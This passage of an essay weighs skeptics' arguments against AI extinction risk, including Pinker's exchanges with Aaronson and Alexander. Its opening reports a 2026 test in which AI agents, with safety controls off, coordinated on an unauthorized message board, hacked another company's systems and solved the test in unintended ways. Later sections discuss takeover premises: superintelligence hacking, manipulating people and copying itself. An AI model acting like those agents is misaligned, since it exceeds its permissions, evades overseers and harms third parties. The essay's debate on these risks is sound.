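The two men then discussed a relevant incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) when the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The safety organization METR investigated, and Shin reports in *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn't the answer* that agents meant to work in isolation found one another on an unauthorized message board. Some 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took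 part in the attack.

Kaplan thinks the public's view of this comes "completely out of science fiction". OpenAI had switched off the models' safety controls, which he considers reasonable in a test, much as an engineer might cut a car's brake line to see what happens. The thousand agents were one program, run many times in parallel to save time. He said the test environment had failed and the agents did not "break out". The people responsible brought to his mind "incompetence and negligence".

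Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told NPR that in the same events the agents understood they were solving the test in a way nobody intended, but "just did not seem to care" (Detrow and Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*). Brumfiel compared this to the story of an AI that covers the earth in paperclips, which he admitted sounds silly.

Even if Kaplan is right about OpenAI, Bourgon could still be right about the agents. If a leading company ran such a test negligently, that is some evidence for the premise that people may fail to keep dangerous systems under control. The brake-line comparison also leaves out that these agents found a channel nobody had meant them to have and used it to coordinate, whereas a car without brakes keeps rolling the way it was going. Kaplan is right that the agents were all one program and not a recruited gang, but that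 isn't obviously reassuring, since copies of one program might find it easier to work together. A skeptic can fairly add that the agents were still only trying to do well on a test. A permanent seizure of power would take several more steps, and the incident is not evidence for all of them.

### Religion

Johnson mainly compares AI warnings to belief in the end times. Some believers, he writes, take comfort in imagining how the world will end, because it reminds them of God's power and they are on his side. He thinks stories of an AI apocalypse similarly make the technology seem powerful and inevitable. In both cases, he adds, some people will be spared if they meet a condition: being faithful, or aligning AI with human values. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said more bluntly that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

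A critic needs three premises to conclude from this likeness that the risk is negligible: that warnings about AI resemble prophecies of the end times, that those prophecies were false, and that this kind of resemblance makes the warnings likely to be false too. Hardly anyone argues for the third. The "if" clause certainly doesn't support it, because any warning about an avoidable danger has one, including a doctor's warning to a smoker that he will die unless he quits.

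The resemblance between AI warnings and religious prophecies would matter if they shared what made the prophecies unreliable. People based the prophecies on revelation, which outsiders couldn't check, and often explained the failure away when the date passed. If people worried about AI treat a founder's writings as scripture, or keep the same conclusion whatever happens, that is a reason to trust them less. The comparison also helps explain why a belief spreads and why people enjoy holding it. Johnson mostly uses it this way, and is less interested in refuting the warnings than in why people who say AI may kill everyone keep building it.

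Steven Poole, reviewing a book about the online community of "Rationalists" who worry about AI, conceded that they might be just another millenarian movement. But he thought we might still need to take them seriously, as we should an asteroid strike, which is unlikely but could cause extinction. This is a sensible reply to name-calling, but it relies on how bad extinction would be, which leaves it open to a sharper religious comparison.

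The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three other AI researchers, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, made that comparison in *Noema* in 2023. Their article, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, likens the concern to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the risk of hell outweighs every other consideration, however unlikely hell is. If people worry about AI for this reason, they are making a mistake, and Richards and colleagues describe it accurately.

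But most people who worry about AI risk don't claim that the probability is tiny, as Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, points out. Hubinger, for example, puts it at more than 10 percent. At 10 percent, the case for concern doesn't depend on infinite stakes, since people buy insurance against much less likely losses. Richards and colleagues can answer that the true probability is far lower. They may be right, but to show it they have to address the argument's premises, which the comparison with Pascal doesn't do.

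They also ask why anyone who found the risk plausible wouldn't try to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centers. They suspect that most researchers would refuse, and so must consider extinction a remote possibility. Since then, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, have called for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with military strikes on illegal data centers as a last resort. So the objection applies only to people who claim to be worried but carry on as before, and it is evidence about their sincerity or courage rather than about AI.

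### Too far away

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then running research at the Chinese company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The joke compresses this argument:

1. AI that could threaten humanity will not exist for a very long time.
2. People can safely ignore a danger that distant until it comes closer.
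3. So nobody needs to worry about it now.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, gave a milder version in *Scientific American*. He reasoned that AI has developed gradually over decades, so "we have plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems".

Most of the dispute has been about when such AI will arrive, but the second premise matters more. How long people can wait depends on both how far off the danger is and how long the solution will take. If making superintelligence safe takes forty years of research, a danger fifty years away is already urgent. Stuart Russell also objected to the comparison with overpopulation on Mars. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there. Unlike overpopulating Mars, building machines with general intelligence is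 a goal of much of the field.

The best defense of Ng is that early work may be wasted because nobody yet knows what the dangerous machine will be like. Richards and colleagues argue that unknowns grow exponentially as one forecasts further ahead, which makes planning impractical. There is some evidence for this in the history of AI safety. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, recalls that around 2008 Yudkowsky was thinking about hand-coded systems and, like most AI researchers then, expected little from neural networks. The systems that now worry people are neural networks. Some of the early reasoning, such as the argument about shutdown, doesn't depend on how a machine works, but plans for controlling hand-coded systems are of limited use for neural networks.

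Forecasts of when such AI will arrive have moved much closer since Ng spoke. In Etzioni's 2016 survey, none of the 80 Fellows who replied expected superintelligence within ten years. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts later asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of beating people at every task. The typical answer was 2060 in their 2022 survey and 2047 in the one they ran a year later. By September 2026 Coxon was telling the public that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These forecasts could be wrong, and the same chatbots may have led all the forecasters to expect too much too soon. Still, someone who says "too far away" in 2026 has to argue for it, because he can no longer rely on most of his colleagues agreeing, as he could in 2015.

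Gary Marcus accepts much of the skeptics' case about dates but rejects their conclusion. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he complains that predictions of imminent AGI have made the AI companies too powerful, and he repeats his view from 2025 that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". But he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, because even ten or twenty years is "not a lot".

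Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and is worried about AI, considers a more careful version of the argument, in which a skeptic assigns a delay to each step: years until AI is smarter than people, more until it spreads through the economy, and more until it can overpower anyone. Together these delays might put the danger a century away, by which time people may know how to handle it. Alexander calls this answer reasonable but says it is hard to pick numbers that don't leave a 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe within the next decade. He doesn't show the calculation, and he seems to be overstating the difficulty. Five premises with a 50 percent chance each have only about a 3 percent chance of all being true, even without a ten-year deadline.

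### Distraction

Richards and colleagues are best known for a different argument. "Our attention is finite," they write, and "prioritizing existential risk may impair our ability to mitigate known risks". They have in mind mass surveillance, disinformation, biased software and the effect of AI on workers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments, researchers and the public can attend to only so many problems.
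2. Attention to extinction by AI comes partly at the expense of AI's present harms.
3. The present harms are certain, and extinction is very unlikely.
4. So extinction by AI should not be a global priority.

The conclusion is about priorities, so it doesn't show that the risk isn't real unless one already assumes premise 3. A critic who says only that the topic is a distraction therefore hasn't given a reason to think extinction unlikely. Alexander makes the same complaint about people who say the real danger is something else, since both dangers could be real.

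Richards and colleagues do defend premise 3. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity until machines had automated the whole economy. Automating it, they say, would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. They also deny that smarter species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, citing the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is believed to have helped cause a mass extinction of animals. This example shows that a species can destroy others without being intelligent, but it does little to show that intelligence is harmless. It may even support the case for concern, since the plants killed animals as a side effect of growing, and people worried about AI fear that it could harm humans in a similar way, without hating them.

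The usual reply is that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building whatever it needed. They answer that we should train people and write software to resist manipulation, as we do with phishing emails. That seems a weak defense against something much cleverer than a scammer. But they have engaged the argument, because they name the inference they reject, give reasons and answer the best-known reply. They also say that some research on the risk should continue, which people who cite them for the word "distraction" tend to leave out.

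Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of Premise 2, which is an empirical claim. In the popular version, as they reconstruct it, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer debate toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. They find little evidence for any of these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have long dominated policy discussions by playing risks down. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

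Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check their examples, which do look somewhat selective. One governor's decisions in one year can't show what governments in general have focused on.

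Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the public's reaction instead. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

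As expected, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right, they would also have lowered concern about immediate harms. These are the headlines' effects on that concern. The adjusted P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests the researchers ran. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

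| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

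Six of the seven effects are in the direction opposite to what the distraction argument implies, though only one of those six is statistically significant. The seventh, a drop in perceived impact in Study 2, falls just short of significance. It didn't reappear in Study 3, a larger experiment in which each person rated every harm instead of one picked at random. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

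So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, contrary to what critics often say. But Richards and colleagues were mainly talking about legislatures that pass a limited number of laws a year and funders with fixed budgets. The study's title somewhat overstates its findings, because someone filling in a survey can give every harm a high score, while a grant committee can't fund everything.

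Talk of extinction might be worthwhile even if it distracts to some degree. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude guide he suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He thinks that people who dismiss the risk, even experts, have rarely asked themselves whether they are that certain. His rule is a good answer to the editorial, which gave no probability. But it shows only that somebody should look into the risk, and Richards and colleagues already agree with that. How much money and attention the risk should get depends on how likely it is and whether the work would help.

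Swoboda and colleagues examine two more arguments that are common in the press. One, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty, is that an AI catastrophe would require human carelessness, ignorance or malice, and that because we already have good reasons to reduce these, there is little need for separate work on AI takeover. They reply that people may have to study takeover to learn which failings matter. If defenders of the argument count every technological disaster as a result of human frailty, their advice to reduce it becomes true but useless.

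The other is the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are nearly worthless, since it could hack systems, persuade people and copy itself. This reply is open to Hutchins's complaint that a hypothetical machine can have any power its author needs. Swoboda and colleagues think the earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build superintelligence, is more promising, but they doubt that people would recognize the moment or cooperate. Their evidence is that no leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. The prospect of cooperation has looked slightly better since September 2026, when, as Detrow and Brumfiel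 report, the heads of the big AI companies agreed that development needs to slow down, though agreeing to this is much easier than doing it.

They conclude that all three arguments raise important points but "fall short of providing compelling reasons" to discount existential risk or give it less priority. They chose the arguments for their popularity, so their conclusion doesn't address the best case a skeptic could make.

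### Reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

People may leave out arguments they know well when they make a remark in an interview or a joke at a conference. Book reviewers have more room, and those who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 were all responding to the same text. The book argues that engineers grow modern AI through training rather than designing it, so they can't control what it will want, and that almost anything it might want would be easier to get without humans around. It also argues that people would have only one chance to get a superintelligence right, and that they would fail. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that the only question that matters about a thesis like this is whether it is correct.

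Alexander accepts most of the book's thesis but puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 percent, and he guesses that MIRI would put it at 95 percent or more. He rejects the idea that a single AI will jump suddenly from safe to unstoppable. In the book's illustrative story, a company discovers a technique that makes its AI far smarter when it runs on more chips. Alexander objects that this is an extra assumption that happens to produce exactly the sudden jump the authors believe in and he doesn't. He expects many competing AIs to improve over several years, which would give people time to catch some of them misbehaving. He admits that he has argued with the authors about this and still doesn't understand why they believe it, and he refers readers to their essay on the subject without answering their best reply.

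Collier, who is also worried about AI, attacks the same step in *Asterisk* and follows its consequences further. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from weaker systems, and then it isn't true that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". She points out that progress has followed fairly predictable trends, and that AI has spent a good while between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky had expected it to cross in almost no time. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump. She printed his reply but disagrees, because without a jump she can't see how he could be certain of doom or certain that every attempt to prevent it would fail. *Contra Collier on IABIED* called her review disappointing and said that Alexander's had kept the big picture in view. The book's defenders don't fully accept her restatement of the argument, but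 she did present Yudkowsky's objection and answer it.

She also argues that the authors' story hasn't changed since 2008, even though the technology has changed completely, and describes their thesis as "selectively permeable to evidence". She doesn't call this a comparison with religion, but it is the only such comparison that would count against the thesis.

The reviewer in *New Scientist* makes three of these dismissals in a few lines, calling the case for drastic action a form of Pascal's wager, complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares's book hardly mentions climate change, and proposing to leave superintelligence to science fiction and work on today's problems. In those lines the reviewer doesn't dispute any premise of the book's argument. The comparison to Pascal's wager is also wrong, because it assumes the argument relies on a tiny probability, and Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction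 is close to certain.

Adam Becker reviewed the book for *The Atlantic* under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, called the review "wonderfully pointed". In the passages Johnson quotes, Becker says that people who predict doom serve the same interests as those who promise salvation, and that the book belongs to a "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation". The first remark is a version of the hype charge and the second is a comparison with religion. Both could be true even if every premise of the book were correct. Shariatmadari (2025) recognises this in his *Guardian* piece, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. He mentions that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, then adds that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

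The two reviewers who singled out a premise had both followed the debate for years and were already worried, which may explain the difference better than greater fairness does. According to Collier, the book spends two sentences of its introduction on the premise of a fast jump and doesn't defend it, and she refers readers who want the argument to Yudkowsky's old blog posts. A reviewer who had read only the book therefore had little argument to answer on that point. But the book devotes whole chapters to what a superintelligence would want, and anyone who reads those can say where they go wrong.

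## Steven Pinker's arguments about AI risk and the replies to them

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language and human progress. Computer scientists, philosophers and bloggers have replied at length to his writing about AI since at least 2018. He has had to face these replies, while most people who call the risk absurd in an interview or book review don't have to face their critics. His main objections have changed little in that time, so one can check how he handled the replies.

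### The chapter in "Enlightenment Now"

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that reason and science have made human life much better. In the chapter "Existential Threats", he considers what might end that progress, and he thinks the fear of AI rests on two mistakes.

Pinker argues that one mistake behind fears of AI is to confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals, he says, and it doesn't supply the goals. Humans compete for power because natural selection shaped them that way, but engineers design AI, so he sees no reason why it should want to rule anybody. He cites women as an example of high intelligence without the urge to conquer.

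Pinker says the other mistake is to think that enough intelligence can solve any problem. He argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, and that a faster computer doesn't make events in the world happen any faster.

Pinker also disputes stories in which a machine follows a badly worded goal literally, such as the AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He calls them self-refuting because they require humans clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant.

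Pinker engages with the arguments for AI risk and gives a reason for each of his objections. He denies the premise that AI systems would seek power with his point about motivation, and the premise that people may fail to control them with his point about testing. His point about misunderstanding bears on the premise about goals.

One of Pinker's arguments undermines another. His point about motivation, that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, is the orthogonality thesis, which helps support the argument he is attacking. He also says that a brilliant machine would surely understand what its makers meant. This answers the worry only if the machine would also act on that understanding, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, he can't assume that it would.

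Pinker argues that balancing conflicting goals sensibly is part of intelligence, so a machine that drowned a town to keep a reservoir at the right level would not be intelligent. Intelligence can be defined that way, but a machine that is unintelligent in Pinker's sense could still be better than any human at engineering and strategy, and it could still drown the town.

The chapter argues that a machine would not want to take over because only evolved creatures have such wants. It also leaves out the best-known reply to this argument, instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described in 2008 and Bostrom had built on in *Superintelligence*. The chapter names premises and gives reasons, but it only partly meets the test of engagement because it does not address this reply.

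Pinker argues that AI will be safe because safety is an ordinary part of engineering. In support, he quotes Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't speak of building bridges that don't fall down, because to them that is just building bridges. But Russell's complaint is that AI researchers have not yet made safety an ordinary part of their work. He answered Pinker in *Human Compatible*, arguing that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail and then preventing those failures. Anyone who cites that culture as a reason to stop pointing out possible failures has misunderstood how it works.

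The fullest attack on the chapter came from Émile Torres, who then wrote as Phil Torres and later co-wrote the TESCREAL paper. Torres traced Pinker's quotations to their sources and argued that Pinker had taken some of them out of context, attacked "a small village of straw men" and ignored the strongest versions of the arguments. (The person who recommended this critique to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now*, admitted to not having read Pinker's book.) Torres's complaint is partly right. The argument for AI risk doesn't require an omniscient or omnipotent AI, and Pinker writes as if it did. But Pinker didn't invent the paperclip machine, which Bostrom made famous. A critic may fairly attack an example that the argument's defenders keep using, even if they mean it only as an illustration.

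Torres then went further in *Salon*, telling readers not to assume that Pinker's scholarship is reliable and to search the book for errors that he had "perhaps intentionally concealed". Pinker replied on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog in *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), which Coyne introduced by remarking that Torres seemed to "have it in for the New Atheists". Checking Pinker's citations is reasonable, since readers take quotations on trust, but neither the hint of deceit nor the remark about New Atheists is relevant to whether a machine would resist being switched off.

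### The exchange with Scott Aaronson

In June 2022 Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus were publicly debating whether language models like GPT-3 would keep improving as companies made them bigger. Pinker and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson were discussing the same question by email with a group that included both men. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker, Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were generally more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while "we Scotts" were more impressed by its abilities.

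Pinker sharpened the point about the potion by arguing that "general intelligence" has no clear meaning when applied to machines. In his view, some people define it as being smarter than humans in every way, which is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined, while others describe a magical power to solve any problem.

Pinker accepts that what psychologists call *g* is real. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and *g* is the statistical factor that captures this shared variation. But he denies that *g* is a mechanism. He compared it to horsepower, which is a good measurement of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves.

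His research helps explain why he insists on this. A blogger who followed the exchange sympathized with him in *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson Debate the Nature of Intelligence and Superintelligence* (2022) and pointed to his years of work on regular and irregular verbs. Pinker's theory is that English speakers produce "walked" with a rule and "went" from memory, so even the past tense takes two mechanisms. After decades of that work, he is not going to be satisfied with the claim that a machine will simply have more intelligence.

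Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence but argued that he didn't need one. He described a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours. Nearly anyone would call that machine superintelligent, he argued, and if the brain is a kind of computer, one way to build it would be to simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron.

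Pinker replied with an analogy to Superman. Anyone can list Superman's powers and would recognize him on sight, he argued, but it doesn't follow that some advanced physiology confers those powers, or that an athlete could gain them by taking more steroids. The skeptic's point is that we will never meet such a being, because people imagined him without asking how he would work. This objection doesn't depend on how the word "superpower" is defined.

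This is Pinker's best engagement with the argument. He restated Aaronson's case, granted what was right in it, and gave a reason for rejecting the rest. He also made a concession, perhaps without noticing. If anyone could recognize a superintelligence on meeting it, then the idea is coherent, and the remaining dispute is whether engineers can build one. An important difference between the two examples is that Superman's flight breaks the laws of physics, while a fast copy of a brain, though far beyond present technology, breaks no known law.

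His point about experiment holds up better against the example. The sped-up Einstein might have written down general relativity in a few days, but he would still have had to wait for the 1919 solar eclipse for the first famous test of its prediction about starlight. How much protection the need for experiment gives depends on the task. Drug trials and particle physics require waiting for physical results at every step, while writing software or persuading somebody over email requires much less of this.

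Commenters on Aaronson's post at the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, picked out a different passage, in which Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would "develop an alpha-male lust for domination". One admirer of his books was "surprised and saddened" that he had been in this debate for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another wondered whether he had simply never read about it or the orthogonality thesis (*Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*).

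Pinker's critics were right that he left out this reply, which doesn't assume that an AI lusts for anything. But ignorance seems a poor explanation for the omission. Pinker had stated the orthogonality thesis in his own words in 2018, and he had already debated on a Future of Life Institute podcast with Russell, who often makes the shutdown argument. It's more likely that he had heard the idea and took it for another projection of human ambition onto machines. If so, he should have explained why to his readers.

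### Abstract chains and diminishing returns

In March 2023 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), which quoted a passage from Pinker that the blogger called harsh but not far from his own view. Pinker wrote that discussions of the threat from AI are "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology, the history of technology". He said that people who worry about the threat start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning on them, adding one dubious assumption after another. He said they share this bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which in his view had gone downhill since they stopped preventing malaria and took up "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers".

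Pinker's general warning about long arguments has some force, but it is an incomplete reply to this one. He expresses distrust of the chain of reasoning and of what he associates it with, without identifying a dubious assumption. These lines are the closest he comes to plain dismissal in his writing on the subject.

He had a more substantive conversation with the writer Richard Hanania, who published their emails in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. The emails followed from Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence, the idea that being smarter helps less and less because many problems are hard for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. For example, suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather ten times more precisely then extends the useful forecast by less than a week, since ten is only a little over three doublings.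 Measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about twenty days. No forecaster, however intelligent, could predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

If power over people is like weather forecasting, a superintelligence might be only somewhat better at getting it than a gifted politician, and the premise that such systems could take control looks much weaker. This is a serious objection to a specific premise. The reply is that contests don't work like forecasts. A chess program can't calculate to the end of the game either, but it wins by calculating a bit further than its opponent. It is an open question whether a struggle between people and machines would be more like forecasting or chess, and the answer probably differs from one part of the struggle to another.

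Hanania acknowledged that he knew "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive", Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, before he began looking into the subject, and that talking to them had shifted his views quite a bit. The emails were therefore a conversation between people whose views were moving in the same direction, which made it comfortable to develop an objection but hard to find its flaws.

### Alexander's challenge

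On September 20, 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position in public against someone who would push back. He offered to meet Pinker anywhere, at any time, and to bet money on the outcome.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine *Quillette*. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complex question to two sides, reward zingers, and depend on who bought tickets. His side had won the only one he had done, in which his opponent Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker added that he likes bets too, but that they should be about verifiable predictions, not how many people in a hall changed their minds.

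These are good reasons, and Alexander accepted them. He agreed in an open letter that such debates are bad for finding the truth, and joked that he had proposed one because California law forbids dueling. He had really wanted to read Pinker's sentences aloud to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each. The refusal probably helped the discussion, since the two men went on to argue at much greater length and with more care than a stage debate would have allowed.

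### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker opens his letter with an argument he has made before. He writes that stories of AI doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI, and finally a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He argues that any real intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

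Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point machines built this way will surpass humans. He says he needs nothing more philosophical than that.

Alexander first supports this with Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-3 couldn't reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Alexander predicted that bigger models would stop making such mistakes, and he recalls Pinker guessing that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models of the day couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

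Alexander's criticism about the trophies is fair, because Pinker's view led him to expect a failure to persist, and it didn't. The second quotation is weaker evidence than Alexander wants it to be. He introduces the series by saying that at each stage Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would get any smarter, but someone can doubt that AI will improve *exponentially* and still expect it to improve.

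Alexander also offers statistical evidence. He notes that Pinker has written well about *g*, and that researchers have found a similar general factor in rats, in primates and across animal species. AI models show one too. By Alexander's account, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variance in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. If eight tests were all equally correlated with one another, a factor that explained 80 percent of their total variance would imply a correlation of about 0.77 between any two of them. You could then predict a lot about how well a model writes code from how well it does on trivia.

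This refutes anyone who says that machine abilities are too scattered for "smarter" to mean anything. It less clearly refutes Pinker, who had already allowed for it in his 2022 horsepower comparison. He can grant that all the scores rise together and still ask why, and whether the cause will keep working. Newer models are bigger than old ones, have learned from more text, and come from companies that know which tests people watch. Any of these would raise many scores at once, even if there were no single thing called intelligence that could be increased without limit. Alexander is a little unfair to Pinker in treating the factor's existence as if it showed that Pinker had contradicted himself.

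Alexander's best argument draws on a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to prove that machines can never be bigger than humans. They argue that "bigger" is hopelessly vague, since some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake may be very long but only inches high. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that words like this are ambiguous in close cases but perfectly usable in extreme ones.

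The joke works against the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. But a cruise ship is bigger than a person in every dimension, and Pinker doubts that AI will be smarter than people in every skill. Alexander concedes that AI is currently "spiky", better than people at many things and worse at others, but replies that if it keeps improving, it should eventually overtake them even where it is weak. The dispute is over whether it will keep improving that far. Alexander is right that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling just below human level, though nobody has shown that it is far above human level in every skill either. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a skeptic who wants to be confident that the risk is negligible than for Alexander, who claims only that the danger is fairly likely.

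Pinker and Alexander could both do without the word "intelligence." The premise at issue is that AI could outperform people at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. It doesn't require omniscience or assume that intelligence is a single quantity. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), written in Rand's voice, credits Pinker for calling intelligence a mechanism and rightly asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" The four kinds of task answer that question. Even if Pinker is right that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, a company could still assemble a collection that beats people at all four. To deny the premise, he has to say which of the four will stay out of reach and why. The need for experiments is the start of an answer for science, but human scientists need experiments too, and the machine only has to do better than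 they do.

### Dominance, and what Pinker concedes

The letter also repeats the objection about motivation. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report based on one in The Decoder, Pinker thinks scenarios like the paperclip maximizer confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate.

Pinker's charge of confusing intelligence with a desire for dominance does not apply to the paperclip story, the example he aims it at. The story deliberately gives the machine no such desire, only the goal of making paperclips. Commenters on the Alignment Forum explained this in 2022, when he made the same charge. The story is open to other objections, for instance that no real system pursues one goal so single-mindedly, and Pinker said something like that in 2018. Defenders reply that money and computing power would also help a system with a dozen goals achieve most of them.

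Pinker has changed his mind on other matters. According to IT之家, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race came from the community that had warned about it.

Pinker's admission about recklessness weakens his argument more than he may realize. In 2018 he argued against the premise about control by saying that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to put it in charge untested. That argument fails if the companies turn out to be reckless. He might reply that recklessness with a chatbot differs from recklessness with a machine that could kill everyone, and that fear or the law will stop the companies in time. But he would then be predicting how institutions will behave, which would not show that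 the story refutes itself.

The risks Pinker does take seriously are terrorism with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI agents without proper constraints. The argument for existential risk begins with the last of these. His remedy is careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and he thinks tales of doom contribute nothing to it. Alexander, who in June put the chance of extinction at 20 percent, wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins observes that both men consider the technology dangerous and want to regulate it, but not ban it. On this evidence, it would be inaccurate to call Pinker a "denier".

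### The question of honor

Alexander also objected to Pinker's conduct. He wrote on X that Pinker's main contributions to public discussion had been "to say, or to boost other people saying," that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, that they neglect near-term harms, and that they are paranoid and deserve to be laughed out of the room. In his open letter, he called Pinker's public writing on the topic "dishonorable".

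Pinker was puzzled by this. He apologized for any offense, called Alexander's integrity inspiring, and said he had never publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him names. He stood by calling most of the scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

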